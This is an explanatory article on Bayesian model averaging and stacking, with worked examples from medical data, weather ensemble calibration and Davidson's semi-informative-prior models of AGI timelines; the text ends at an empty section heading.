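# Bayesian model averaging in forecasting and in AI timeline models

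## How to average over models instead of choosing one

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) combines forecasts from several statistical models. A model is a set of assumptions that turns data into probabilities for some unknown quantity, such as next year's oil price or how long a patient will live. Those probabilities are the model's predictive distribution. BMA takes a weighted average of these distributions, where each model's weight is the probability, given the data, that it is the right one.

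Sroka, Lee and colleagues (2006), in *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging*, date the first mention of combining models to 1963 and the basic form of Bayesian model averaging (BMA) to 1978, though the calculations were difficult until the 1990s. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) explained the method in a tutorial, *Bayesian model averaging*, and three other statisticians, including David Draper and Edward George, commented on it in the same journal issue. Weather forecasters have since adopted the method, and some forecasters of advanced AI also average their models.

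The usual alternative to averaging is to try several models on the data, keep the one that looks best and report its forecast with a margin of error. That margin covers chance variation and uncertainty about the model's parameters, which are numbers estimated from the data, such as a growth rate. It doesn't cover the possibility that the analyst chose the wrong model, so it is too narrow.

Searching for the best model can by itself make noise look like a strong finding by the usual standards. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, describes simulations in which the outcome was unrelated to any of the available predictors. A valid test of the fitted model should then have given an average p-value (the probability of so good a fit by chance alone) of 0.5. Every strategy that used one of two standard automatic methods to select variables gave an average below 0.01,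 and the most opportunistic of the 114 strategies averaged well below 0.001.

### The formula

BMA rests on the law of total probability: to find the probability of something, go through the possible cases, multiply the probability of each case by the probability of the thing in that case, and add up. Here the cases are "model 1 is right", "model 2 is right" and so on. Write y for the unknown quantity, D for the data and Mₖ for model number k:

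p(y | D) = Σₖ p(y | Mₖ, D) × p(Mₖ | D)

The first factor is the predictive distribution of model k, and the second is its posterior weight, the probability of the model given the data. In *BMA*, Raftery, Painter and Volinsky (2005) add the condition that one of the models on the list is correct. In most real problems none of them is, so the weights need a different justification.

Bayes' theorem supplies the weights:

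p(Mₖ | D) = p(D | Mₖ) p(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(D | Mⱼ) p(Mⱼ)

The prior weight p(Mₖ) is the probability of the model before the data, and analysts often make it equal for all models. The other ingredient, p(D | Mₖ), is the marginal likelihood. It is the probability that the model gave to the observed data, as an average over all the values its parameters could take, with each value counting in proportion to its prior probability:

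p(D | Mₖ) = ∫ p(D | θ, Mₖ) p(θ | Mₖ) dθ

A more flexible model can nearly always fit the data better at its best setting. The marginal likelihood averages the probability of the data over all of a model's settings, weighted by their prior probabilities, so it penalises flexibility that the data don't justify. Suppose one model assumes that a coin is fair, while another allows any bias and treats every bias as equally likely beforehand. The coin lands heads six times in ten. The probability of that count is 0.205 under the fair-coin model and 0.251 under the flexible model at its best setting, a 60% chance of heads. But the flexible model also includes coins that almost always or almost never land heads, and its average over all settings is only 1/11, or 0.091. With equal priors, the fair-coin model gets 69% of the weight. If the coin had landed heads nine times in ten, the flexible model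 would have been ahead by about nine to one.

### Three models of one date

Three hypothetical models forecast the year of a technological milestone and have equal prior probabilities. The natural logarithms of their marginal likelihoods are −100, −101 and −103. Only the differences between these values affect the weights, so the likelihoods can be expressed relative to the first model's, as 1, 0.368 and 0.050. Dividing each by their sum, 1.418, gives the weights.

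| Model | Log marginal likelihood | Posterior weight | Forecast and standard deviation | Within-model variance | Between-model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2032" | −100 | 0.705 | 2032 ± 2 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| "2040" | −101 | 0.260 | 2040 ± 4 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| "2060" | −103 | 0.035 | 2060 ± 8 | 2.2 | 21.8 |
| BMA | | 1 | 2035 ± 6.6 | 9.2 | 34.8 |

(Rounding accounts for the odd last digit.) An analyst who keeps only the best model reports 2032, give or take two years. The average has its mean at 2035, and its standard deviation is more than three times as large. The last two columns show where the extra spread comes from. For weights wₖ, model means μₖ, model standard deviations σₖ and an overall mean μ, the variance splits in two:

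variance = Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ)²

The left-hand sum, 9.2, is the uncertainty inside the models. The right-hand sum, 34.8, is the disagreement between them, which an analyst who picks one model leaves out entirely. Almost nobody would have picked the 2060 model, which has 3.5% of the weight, but it contributes 63% of the between-model variance because it is 25 years from the mean and the formula squares that distance. The width of an averaged forecast can therefore depend on whether an unlikely model should get 3% or 1% of the weight, which is about the hardest thing to know about that model.

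The standard deviation is also a poor summary of a mixture like this one. Someone who read "2035 ± 6.6" as a single bell curve would put a 16% chance on a date before the middle of 2028, but the mixture gives under 3% if each model's own distribution is a bell curve. Under the same assumption, averaging mainly changes the late end of the forecast. The 90% interval runs from 2029 to 2035 for the best model and from 2029 to 2046 for the average, and the chance that the milestone comes after 2040 rises from about one in 30,000 to 16%.

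### When there are too many models to add up

The sum is easy to compute with three models. In regression, the question is often which of many variables to include, and every combination of variables is a separate model. Raftery and colleagues point out that 30 candidate variables give about a billion models. The integral for each marginal likelihood can also be difficult to compute.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a common shortcut for the integral. It scores a model by taking the log-likelihood at the model's best setting and subtracting half the logarithm of the number of observations for each parameter. With 251 observations, an additional parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by about 2.8 to improve the score. The BIC is minus twice this score, so if two models' BICs differ by 1.51, the model with the lower BIC gets e^0.755, or 2.1, times the weight of the other.

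Two well-known methods make the sum over models manageable. Occam's window drops any model whose posterior probability is too far below the best model's, then drops any model that contains a simpler, more probable one as a special case. The other method samples models with a program that moves from one to another. The program always accepts a move to a more probable model and accepts a move to a less probable one only some of the time, so that it visits each model in proportion to its posterior weight. The average over the visited models approximates the full sum.

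Excluding improbable models with Occam's window can change a forecast substantially. Sroka and colleagues give an example with a cutoff of twenty to one. The Bayes factor favoring the 2032 model over the 2060 model is 20.1, so the 2060 model would just miss the window. (The Bayes factor is the ratio of marginal likelihoods, which Kass and Raftery (1995) define as the posterior odds when the prior odds are even.) Without the 2060 model, the standard deviation drops from 6.6 years to 4.5, and the chance of a date after 2050 drops from 3.3% to 0.2%. In his comment on Hoeting and colleagues, George raised the related concern that a large family of similar models can together hold a good share of the probability even though each is too improbable to enter the window. Sampling would tend to find such a family.

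### Why the weights depend on each model's own priors

Even with equal prior weights on the models, the priors over their parameters can favor some models over others, because each model's parameter prior directly affects its marginal likelihood. In their rejoinder to the comments, Hoeting and colleagues show that for wide priors the marginal likelihood falls approximately as σ to the power −d, where σ is the width of the prior and d is the number of parameters.

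Suppose the 2060 model has one parameter, and its author makes the prior on it ten times as wide. The data constrain the parameter about as tightly as before, so the model's forecast stays at 2060. But its marginal likelihood falls to roughly a tenth of its previous value, which cuts the model's weight from 3.5% to 0.4% and the standard deviation of the average from 6.6 years to 4.7. The averaged forecast has become more confident because one assumption became vaguer. Lecture slides from Duke University, *Bayesian Model Averaging* (2018), warn that vague priors may lead to paradoxes, and this is an example. With a wide enough prior on its extra parameters, a complex model loses to a simple one on almost any data.

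In their rejoinder, Hoeting and colleagues advise making the prior wide enough to be nearly flat wherever the data make the parameter plausible, and not much wider. The BIC corresponds to a parameter prior with about as much information as a single observation, although the analyst never writes that prior down. Critics consider that prior too wide and think the BIC therefore favors simple models too much. Hoeting and colleagues accept that the BIC is conservative and suggest reporting its results as a baseline, because an effect that the BIC results support has good evidence behind it.

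### How much averaging gains on real data

The tutorial tests BMA on two medical data sets. Readers who want to follow its formulas will need the corrected version, because a printing malfunction removed every minus sign from the original (Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, 2000, *Correction to*).

The liver-disease example uses a clinical trial of 312 patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, which ran from 1974 to 1984. Eight patients had missing data and were excluded, leaving 304 patients, 123 deaths and 15 candidate predictors of survival. Stepwise selection (an automatic routine that drops variables one at a time) chose the most probable model, but that model had only 17% of the posterior probability. A model that other statisticians had published for these data had 5%. Single-model analysis also made some effects look more certain than they were. The level of copper in the urine had a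 p-value of 0.009 in the stepwise model, which most researchers would call strong evidence, but BMA gave a 72% probability that copper belonged in the model.

Hoeting and colleagues randomly split the patients in half, fitted each method on one half and scored its predictions on the other, which contained 61 deaths. The score is the sum of the negative log probabilities that a method assigned to what happened, so lower is better. BMA scored 217.1, the stepwise model 220.7 and the single most probable model 221.6. The gap between BMA and the stepwise model equals about 6% more probability per death. They also used each method to sort the test patients into low, medium and high risk. Of the patients BMA classed as high-risk, 81% died, compared with 75% for the stepwise model and 72% for the most probable model.

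In his published comment, Draper added error bars to those percentages, giving 81 ± 5, 75 ± 6 and 72 ± 6. For the low-risk and medium-risk groups together, the death rates were 18%, 19% and 17%, each ± 4 points. He called this "hardly a rousing victory for BMA". The raw counts, which Sroka and colleagues reproduce, support him. The high-risk group had 43 deaths and 10 survivors under BMA, and 43 deaths and 14 survivors under stepwise, so the six-point difference comes from only four patients, which is weak evidence. Draper thought that many repeated random splits would probably show a statistically significant advantage for BMA, but one that was small in practice.

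The second example predicts men's body fat from 13 simple measurements, such as weight and wrist size. The data come from *Fitting Percentage of Body Fat to Simple Body Measurements* (Johnson, 1996) and cover 252 men whose body fat had been measured accurately by underwater weighing. Hoeting and colleagues dropped one man with an impossible recorded height and computed all 8,192 possible models, with equal priors. The best model had 14% of the posterior probability, and the top ten together had 57%. A replication on R-bloggers, *Replicating the Body Fat Example from "Bayesian Model Averaging"*, put different priors on the parameters and got 20% for the best model from the same data. Three standard selection methods all chose the same eight-variable model, but their agreement was no reason to trust its 90% intervals, which contained too few of the men held back for testing.

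BMA did better here, but Draper proposed skipping selection and using all 13 measurements as a simpler alternative. That model's 90% intervals contained the truth for 86.4% of the test men, with an error of 3.3 points. This beat every standard selection method in the tutorial, though not BMA. Draper then simulated a data set with the same structure and ten times as many men, and the full model's coverage on new cases rose to 89.2%, almost the intended 90%. He explains that the harm from choosing a model depends on the number of observations per predictor. Averaging therefore helps little when data are plentiful. It helps most when data are scarce and many models are plausible, but that is also when the weights depend most on the priors.

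In their rejoinder, Hoeting and colleagues defend BMA on other grounds. They agree in principle with Draper's argument that the choice of model should depend on its purpose, but find this hard to put into practice because somebody has to assign a value to every outcome. They add that in many cases the real decision is about something other than models, such as which treatment a doctor should choose. The doctor can calculate the expected benefit of each treatment under the averaged distribution without choosing a model. That seems right, and it makes averaging useful even where it improves average accuracy only slightly. For example, a planner who would suffer badly from a milestone after 2040 needs to know that the probability of this is 16%.

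None of this helps with possibilities that the average leaves out. In Draper's example, a Stanford University working group collected oil-price forecasts in 1980 from ten leading econometric models under twelve scenarios for supply, demand and growth. The group's report concentrated on one "reference" scenario. Under that scenario, an equal-weight average of the ten models put the 1986 price at about $39, with 90% limits of $27 and $51. Governments and companies invested an estimated $500 billion in the early 1980s based on forecasts like these. The actual price was about $13, and one of the eleven scenarios left out of the average was rather like what happened.

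## How to fit weights to past forecasts when no model is true

A list of models usually leaves out the true one, much as the oil forecasters' average left out the scenario that came closest to what happened. Statisticians call this misspecification. The posterior weights still add up to one, but they can't be the probabilities that each model is right. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to the model closest to the truth, even when a mixture of several would forecast better.

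"Closest" here means having the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. If p(x) is the true probability of outcome x and q(x) is the model's, the divergence is

KL(p, q) = Σₓ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The divergence is how much log score (the log of the probability given to what happened) a forecaster loses per observation, on average, by using q instead of p. It is zero only if p and q are the same.

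### Two wrong models of a fair coin

Suppose a coin is fair, but the only models on the list are A, which gives heads a probability of 0.40, and B, which gives it 0.62. The divergence from the truth is 0.0204 for A and 0.0297 for B, so each toss raises the log odds in favour of A by about 0.00925 on average. With equal priors, the expected log odds after 1,000 tosses are 9.25, which corresponds to odds of about 10,000 to 1 for A. BMA then forecasts a 0.40 chance of heads. A mixture with 54.5% of the weight on A and 45.5% on B forecasts 0.5.

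Individual runs vary widely around that average. After 1,000 tosses, the log odds have a standard deviation of about 14, so B is ahead in about a quarter of runs. In nearly nine runs out of ten, BMA puts more than 95% of the weight on one model, even though both are wrong, and sometimes that model is the worse one. After 10,000 tosses, B leads in only about 2% of runs, but the forecast is still wrong, at 0.40 nearly every time.

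The reason is that BMA compares two hypotheses about the whole record: either A describes every toss or B does. In a mixture, a fresh draw decides which model applies to each toss. For models without adjustable parameters, the two probabilities of the data are:

BMA: p(D) = Σₖ p(Mₖ) Πᵢ p(yᵢ | Mₖ)

Mixture: p(D) = Πᵢ Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | Mₖ)

BMA multiplies each model's probabilities over the whole record before averaging across models, so small differences between the models compound. The mixture averages the models separately for each observation, so more data make the weights more precise without pushing them towards 0 or 1.

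### Three cases, and what a prior weight means in each

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, distinguish three cases. In the M-closed case, the true model is on the list but nobody knows which it is, and BMA is appropriate. In the M-complete case, a true model exists but is not on the list, and the analyst keeps using the listed models because they are easier to compute or explain. In the M-open case, the analyst knows the true model is not on the list and cannot write it down, perhaps for lack of time or expertise. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, reserve "M-open" for problems where nobody can even conceive of a true model.

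Outside the M-closed case, it's unclear what a prior weight means, since nobody believes that any of the models is true. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, treats it as a belief about which models would be useful proxies for the real process. That seems a reasonable justification for the prior, but it doesn't stop the posterior weights from concentrating on one model.

### Stacking

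An analyst who uses stacking doesn't ask which model is true, and instead chooses the weights that give the combined forecast the best score on data held out from fitting. With the log score, the weights maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ), with all wₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ wₖ = 1

where y₋ᵢ is all the data except observation i. The analyst fits each model without observation i, records the probability it gives to that observation, and repeats this for every observation before searching for the best weights. Holding observations out prevents a flexible model from earning weight by memorising the data. Because so much refitting is slow, Yao and colleagues approximate the held-out probabilities from a single fit, and refit only where a diagnostic shows that the approximation is poor.

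The coin models have no parameters to refit, so stacking matches the mixture's chance of heads to the observed frequency. After 1,000 tosses, that frequency is within 0.016 of the true chance of heads in about two-thirds of runs.

Yao and colleagues show the same contrast with data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and eight candidate models, which are bell curves of variance 1 centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. BMA converges on the curve centred on 3, while stacking combines several curves and gets a better log score at all but the smallest sample sizes. No mixture of the eight curves can match the true one exactly. A 60/40 mix of the curves centred on 3 and 4 has the right mean but a variance of 1.24 instead of 1. Its divergence from the truth is about 0.01, against 0.08 for the curve centred on 3.

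They then added copies of the curve centred on 4. Each copy gets its own share of prior weight, so BMA's forecast got worse as they added more, while stacking's didn't change. With 15 observations that average 3.4, the curve centred on 4 has 18% of the posterior weight if it is listed once, but five copies together have 53%. An analyst can correct for this by giving similar models less prior weight, but has to notice the similarity first.

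Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024) prove in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* that, for a class of linear regressions, the stacked prediction does at least as well as any single model on the list with enough data. But Yao and colleagues found stacking unstable in very small samples, and their approximation was poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

Some problems are badly suited to any weighted average. Le and Clarke give an example with two unrelated explanatory variables and two models that each include one of them. If the weights have to add to one, each model gets a weight of one half, and the combined prediction is half the size it should be. The models describe different parts of the outcome, so the analyst should add their contributions or, better, build one model with both variables.

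### The case for BMA when every model is wrong

George argued in 1999, in a passage Steel quotes, that averages of models form a richer class than the models themselves, so BMA can approximate a true model that is not on the list better than any single selected model can. Simulations by Yao and colleagues partly support this. In one, the outcome depended weakly on 15 variables, and each of 15 regressions used only one of them. BMA beat both methods of picking a single model, but its advantage disappeared as the sample grew and its weights concentrated on one regression. Stacking beat all three. In a second simulation, the true model was on the list, but BMA still did badly in large samples because of the priors on the models' parameters.

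If the forecaster starts with equal priors on K models and updates the weights after every observation, BMA's total log score is never more than log K below the best model's. This is because the probability BMA gives to the whole record is the prior-weighted average of the models' probabilities, which is at least 1/K of the best model's probability. For the two coin models, log K is 0.69, however long the record. BMA is therefore a safe replacement for picking one model, but with plenty of data it can be a poor replacement for a good mixture. Over 1,000 tosses, the 54.5/45.5 mixture beats model A's total log score by 20.4 on average.

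Concentrated weights don't always make forecasts worse, though. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 250 candidate statistical programs from a plain-English description of a problem. They fitted the valid programs to data on expected yearly losses from natural hazards in 20 US counties. BMA put at least 99.8% of the weight on one program in each of the three tasks (hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires). Stacking, with a penalty for departing from the BMA weights, split the weight mainly between two programs in each task, for example 59% and 41% for floods.

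BMA and stacking scored nearly the same on ten held-out counties. BMA scored −5.983 on hurricanes and −177.922 on wildfires, stacking scored −5.999 and −177.897, and both scored −370.340 on floods. The flood result suggests that the two programs were making almost identical forecasts. If so, splitting the weight between them adds almost no uncertainty to the forecast. The authors say that stacking represents uncertainty about the models better, but ten counties per task are too few to show whether its forecasts are better calibrated.

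### Fitting weights to weather forecasts

Unlike most users of BMA, weather forecasters get new outcomes every day. They often run a model several times from different starting conditions, which produces a group of forecasts called an ensemble. The spread of the ensemble reflects the uncertainty in the forecast but usually understates it.

Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues, in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (2005), studied an ensemble of five forecasts of surface temperature in the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead between January and June 2000. If the ensemble were calibrated, the observed temperature would be equally likely to fall below all five forecasts, above all five, or in any of the four gaps between them. The range of the forecasts should therefore have contained 67% of the observations, but it contained 29%.

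Their method has three steps:

1. Correct each forecast's bias by fitting a straight line that predicts the observed temperature from that forecast.
2. Put a normal distribution around each corrected forecast, with the same standard deviation σ for all five.
3. Choose the weights and σ that give the highest probability to the observations of the previous 25 days for which there were data, and repeat the fit each day as the window moves forward.

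Step 3 uses the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which treats which forecast was best at each place on each day as a hidden variable. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and σ, then computes the probability that each forecast was the best one in each case. This probability is higher if the forecast has a large weight and was close to the observed temperature. The new weight of a forecast is the average of its probabilities over all cases, and the new σ² is the average squared error, weighted by the same probabilities. The algorithm repeats the two calculations until the weights and σ almost stop changing. Raftery and colleagues then adjust σ slightly to improve a score for the whole distribution.

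Although the method is called BMA, its hidden variable is which forecast is best at this place today, and the answer can change from one case to the next. The weights are therefore mixture weights, as in the second formula for the coin, and they don't have to concentrate on one forecast as the record grows. The objective is close to stacking's, except that it scores the weights on the same days used to fit them.

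### A forecast for Packwood

The paper illustrates the method with a forecast for Packwood, a town in Washington State, for 14 June 2000. The table gives root-mean-square errors (the square root of the average squared error) over the 25-day window, after bias correction.

| Source of starting conditions | Corrected forecast (kelvin) | Error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVN (US weather service) | 285.2 | 3.11 | 0.38 |
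| ETA (US weather service) | 291.2 | 3.17 | 0.27 |
| NGM (US weather service) | 292.4 | 3.22 | 0.03 |
| GEM (Canada) | 290.8 | 3.36 | 0.24 |
| NOGAPS (US Navy) | 285.5 | 3.49 | 0.08 |

The forecasts form two groups about six degrees apart, so the combined distribution has two humps. Its mean, 288.4, is in the gap between them and not close to any of the five forecasts. The actual temperature was 292.6, which was above all five forecasts but inside the 90% interval, because the method adds the typical error of a single forecast to the disagreement between forecasts.

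The NGM forecast was the closest that day, but it had the smallest weight. Its past forecasts had the third-lowest error, but they were nearly redundant because their correlation was 0.98 with the ETA forecasts and 0.95 with the AVN forecasts. The Canadian and Navy forecasts had larger errors but got more weight because they were less correlated with the rest. A fitted weight therefore measures what a forecast adds to the others, and a low one doesn't show that the forecast is bad.

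The NGM weight averaged less than 0.04 over the evaluation period. When Raftery and colleagues dropped that forecast, the coverage and width of the 90% intervals stayed the same and the error fell from 2.94 to 2.93. The university removed the NGM forecast from the ensemble in August 2000. Raftery and colleagues could detect the redundancy because they had many past cases in which to compare the forecasts. Forecasters of advanced AI don't have those cases, so they can't use this approach to detect when their methods agree because they share assumptions.

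### How much the weights contributed

Over the evaluation period, the 90% intervals contained 90.0% of the observations. They were 9.6 degrees wide on average, 66% narrower than intervals from climatology (the overall distribution of temperatures in the data). Both figures make the method look somewhat better than it is. The 25-day window was chosen by comparing several lengths on the same data used for the evaluation, and coverage reached 90.0% at that length. The climatology intervals were also easy to beat, since they were the same for every place and every day from winter to summer. Still, the method replaced a range that held 29% of observations, when it should have held 67%, with an interval that held 66.9%. The choice of window can't explain much of that large improvement.

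The gain in accuracy was smaller. The combined forecast had a root-mean-square error of 2.94 degrees, compared with 3.15 for the best raw forecast and 3.01 for the best bias-corrected one. Bias correction alone accounts for two-thirds of the gain (0.14 of 0.21 degrees). The other 0.07 came from combining the forecasts, but not necessarily from the fitted weights. The only equal-weight average in the comparison used the raw forecasts, and its error was 3.18. An equal-weight average of the corrected forecasts would have been a fairer test of the fitted weights.

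### Short records and equal weights

Wilson, Beauregard and colleagues applied the method to 16 forecasts at 21 Canadian weather stations over a year in *Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the Canadian Ensemble Prediction System* (2007). They fitted the weights separately for each station, so a 40-day window held only about 40 observations. Bias correction and BMA each improved the score by about 0.2 degrees. But the weights could change a lot from one day to the next, even though only one case in 40 had changed. Up to 75% of the weights were small, and several hundred were close to one. Averaged over all stations and the full year, the weights of the 16 forecasts were roughly equal.

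The authors suspected some overfitting, meaning that the weights were partly fitted to noise in the window. When they stopped the EM algorithm earlier, the weights spread out and the forecasts for new days improved slightly, by about 0.05 degrees. But they thought redundancy among the forecasts was the more likely reason for so many small weights.

Hamill (2006), in *Comments on "Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the Canadian Ensemble Prediction System"*, tested the overfitting explanation on an ensemble whose correct weights were known to be equal. The 14 forecasts came from one model with small random-like disturbances to its starting conditions, so no forecast was better than another in the long run. With 40 days of training data, the algorithm still produced very unequal weights. As it ran longer, it fit the training days better and other days worse.

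On a skill scale where climatology scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1, the fitted weights scored 0.35 and equal weights 0.38. With 22 years of training data, both scored 0.410. The extra data improved the forecasts in other ways, but letting the weights vary never improved them.

Hamill's test favours equal weights by design, and forecasts from different sources can differ in quality. But they have to differ a lot before unequal weights help much. For example, if two unbiased forecasts have independent errors with variances of 9 and 11, the best weights are 55% and 45%, which give the average an error variance of 4.95. Equal weights give 5.00, only 1% worse. If the forecaster instead uses 75% and 25% because of a poor estimate from a short record, the variance is 5.75.

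For small samples, Hamill suggests making each weight inversely proportional to its forecast's squared error. This rule ignores correlations, so it requires estimating fewer quantities. Applied to the errors in the Packwood table, it gives weights of 0.22, 0.21, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.17. The combined forecast is 289.1 degrees, against 289.0 with equal weights. A forecaster with a short record should probably start from equal weights and change them only if that improves forecasts of held-out cases.

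## How to update weights when the event has not happened

Weather forecasters can fit model weights to a record of past outcomes. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), the only outcome available for updating the weights is that nobody has built it yet. Tom Davidson worked out how much a forecaster can learn from that in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

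### Research as repeated trials

Davidson's models treat AI research as a series of trials, such as calendar years, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every value of the unknown chance as equally likely beforehand. After n trials without a success, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so there were 64 failed years by the end of 2020, and the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. But it would also have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious goal.

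Davidson therefore uses a family of models with four adjustable inputs. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance that the first trial produces AGI. The start date determines when failures begin to count. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, as if the forecaster had already seen v successes in v × N imaginary trials. After n real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

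1 / (N + n/v)

If the prior has one virtual success and the chance of success on the first trial is 1/100, then 100 failures cut the chance on the next trial to 1/200. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example with ten virtual successes, where the same failures cut the chance only to 1/110. Davidson prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

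The remaining input is the definition of a trial. A trial can be a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done, or a 1% increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system so far. The percentage definitions give more trials per year when research is growing fast. Davidson took 4.3% a year as typical growth for a research field and estimated 11% for AI, so one year of AI research counts as about two and a half typical years. If a typical year has a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% with calendar years and 8% with researcher-years. His central estimate with computation is 15%, partly because half the weight goes to models with a recent start date, which include few failed trials.

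The first-trial probability matters most, and no data set supplies it. Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious goals of scientific fields and thought that such a goal should have at least a 5% chance of success in its first 50 years, which implies a first-trial probability of about 1/1,000 or more. He also compared AGI with technologies that transformed work and society. He counts only two such developments, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and concluded from them that the figure should be at most 1/100. Within that range he chose 1/300. (Epoch AI gives his best guess as 4%, but that is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.)

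Later research builds on earlier work, so research isn't a series of identical draws. Davidson tested how much this matters using models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, while keeping the chance of AGI in the first 100 years the same. The calendar-year figure for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with 100. The first-trial probability matters more, since raising it from 1/1,000 to 1/100 increases the figure from 1.5% to 8.9%.

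### How much 64 years without AGI can show

A forecaster who finds several of these models plausible can put a hyperprior on them, meaning a set of prior weights on rival priors. The forecaster then updates those weights by ordinary BMA on the fact that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020.

Davidson at first thought this update was optional, but he found that fixed weights lead to contradictions. Suppose a button either has a 50% chance of making a sound on each press or never makes one, and the two possibilities have equal prior weights. Someone who never changes the weights gives each press a 25% chance of a sound, and so gives three presses a 58% chance of at least one. But that person also thinks there is a 50% chance that the button can't make a sound, so the chance of hearing one can't be more than 50%. With updating, the chance of at least one sound in three presses is 44%.

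With one virtual success, the chance that a trial fails after j earlier failures is (N − 1 + j)/(N + j). When these chances are multiplied over n years, nearly everything cancels:

p(no AGI in n years) = (N − 1) / (N − 1 + n)

This is the model's marginal likelihood. Take two models with calendar-year trials, a 1956 start and equal prior weights:

| | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
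| Chance of no AGI in 64 years | 0.607 | 0.940 | |
| Posterior weight | 0.39 | 0.61 | |
| Chance of AGI in the next 16 years | 8.9% | 1.5% | 5.2% with prior weights, 4.4% with posterior weights |

Updating on the whole history of AI research lowers the averaged forecast by less than one percentage point, while the two models' forecasts differ by more than seven. The evidence is weak because both models assigned a fairly high probability to what happened, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.55 in favour of N = 1,000.

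Six more years without AGI, to the end of 2026, would raise the ratio to 1.60 and the weight on N = 1,000 from 60.7% to 61.5%. The averaged chance of AGI by 2036 would fall to 2.7%, almost entirely because ten years would be left instead of 16.

Even a very long wait wouldn't decide between the two AGI models. The ratio reaches 3 after 282 years without AGI and can never exceed 999/99, or about 10.1. By contrast, the weights on the two wrong models of a coin moved towards 0 and 1. After n years without AGI, when n is large, both AGI models put the chance of AGI in the next year at roughly 1/n, so another year without it hardly distinguishes between them. For any period that matters to a planner, the posterior weights stay close to the prior ones.

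The update reduces a model's weight more if the model gave AGI a good chance of arriving early. For example, if two models have equal prior weights and first-trial probabilities of 1/10 and 1/100, the weight of the 1/10 model falls from 50% to 17%, and the forecast for 2036 falls from 13% to 10%.

Updating can also have an odd effect if the forecaster gives some weight to AGI being impossible, which fits the record perfectly. Davidson tried putting 20% of the prior weight on impossibility and 80% on a single model. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the weight on impossibility rises to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. With 1/10, the weight rises to 67%, and the chance is 5.9%. The higher first-trial probability produces the lower forecast because it fits the record worse, so more weight shifts to impossibility.

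### Davidson's weights and results

Davidson made low, central and high estimates with different inputs:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% later | 20% on 1956, 80% later |
| Prior weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Prior weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
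| Prior weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Prior weight on impossibility | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson says he set the weights "using intuition". Updating the central weights with the likelihoods implied by his other tables changes them only slightly, from 30%, 30%, 30% and 10% to roughly 33%, 26%, 28% and 13%, and lowers the 2036 forecast by less than half a percentage point. The calculation is formally BMA, but the answer depends almost entirely on judgments he made before using the evidence. He considers 1% and 18% reasonable bounds. They show how far the forecast moves when he changes the inputs, but nobody could test their calibration as they could for a 90% temperature interval.

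### What the framework leaves out

Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and was told each year only the inputs to AI research and whether AGI existed, and he asked what that person should believe. He deliberately excluded evidence about what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and what AI researchers expect. He offered the result as a starting point for readers to adjust with that evidence.

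In 2021 Davidson thought the framework's near-term forecasts were too high, because the best systems of the time were far from AGI. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 cuts his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. In a shorter account, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, he adds that ruling it out until the end of 2028 roughly halves the original estimate.

The 4.6% isn't a current forecast, because the framework counts every year since 2020 as a failure and leaves out what AI systems have learned to do in that time. A forecaster who thinks that AI has come much closer to AGI since 2021 has to add that evidence separately, and it could easily outweigh an update that moves a likelihood ratio from 1.55 to 1.60.

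Davidson has since acknowledged that his range for the first-trial probability may reflect his knowledge that AGI had not arrived. If so, he counted the same failures twice, once in the prior and once in the update, and the range is too low. Robin Hanson, an economist who reviewed the report, was more comfortable using such a simple model to estimate a median date than to estimate the chance of an early arrival, where errors in the shape of the distribution matter most. The 2036 forecast is an estimate of early arrival. Epoch AI concluded from the report in 2022 that AGI within this century is at least plausible, and that the failure to build it so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036.

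### Whether one probability is enough

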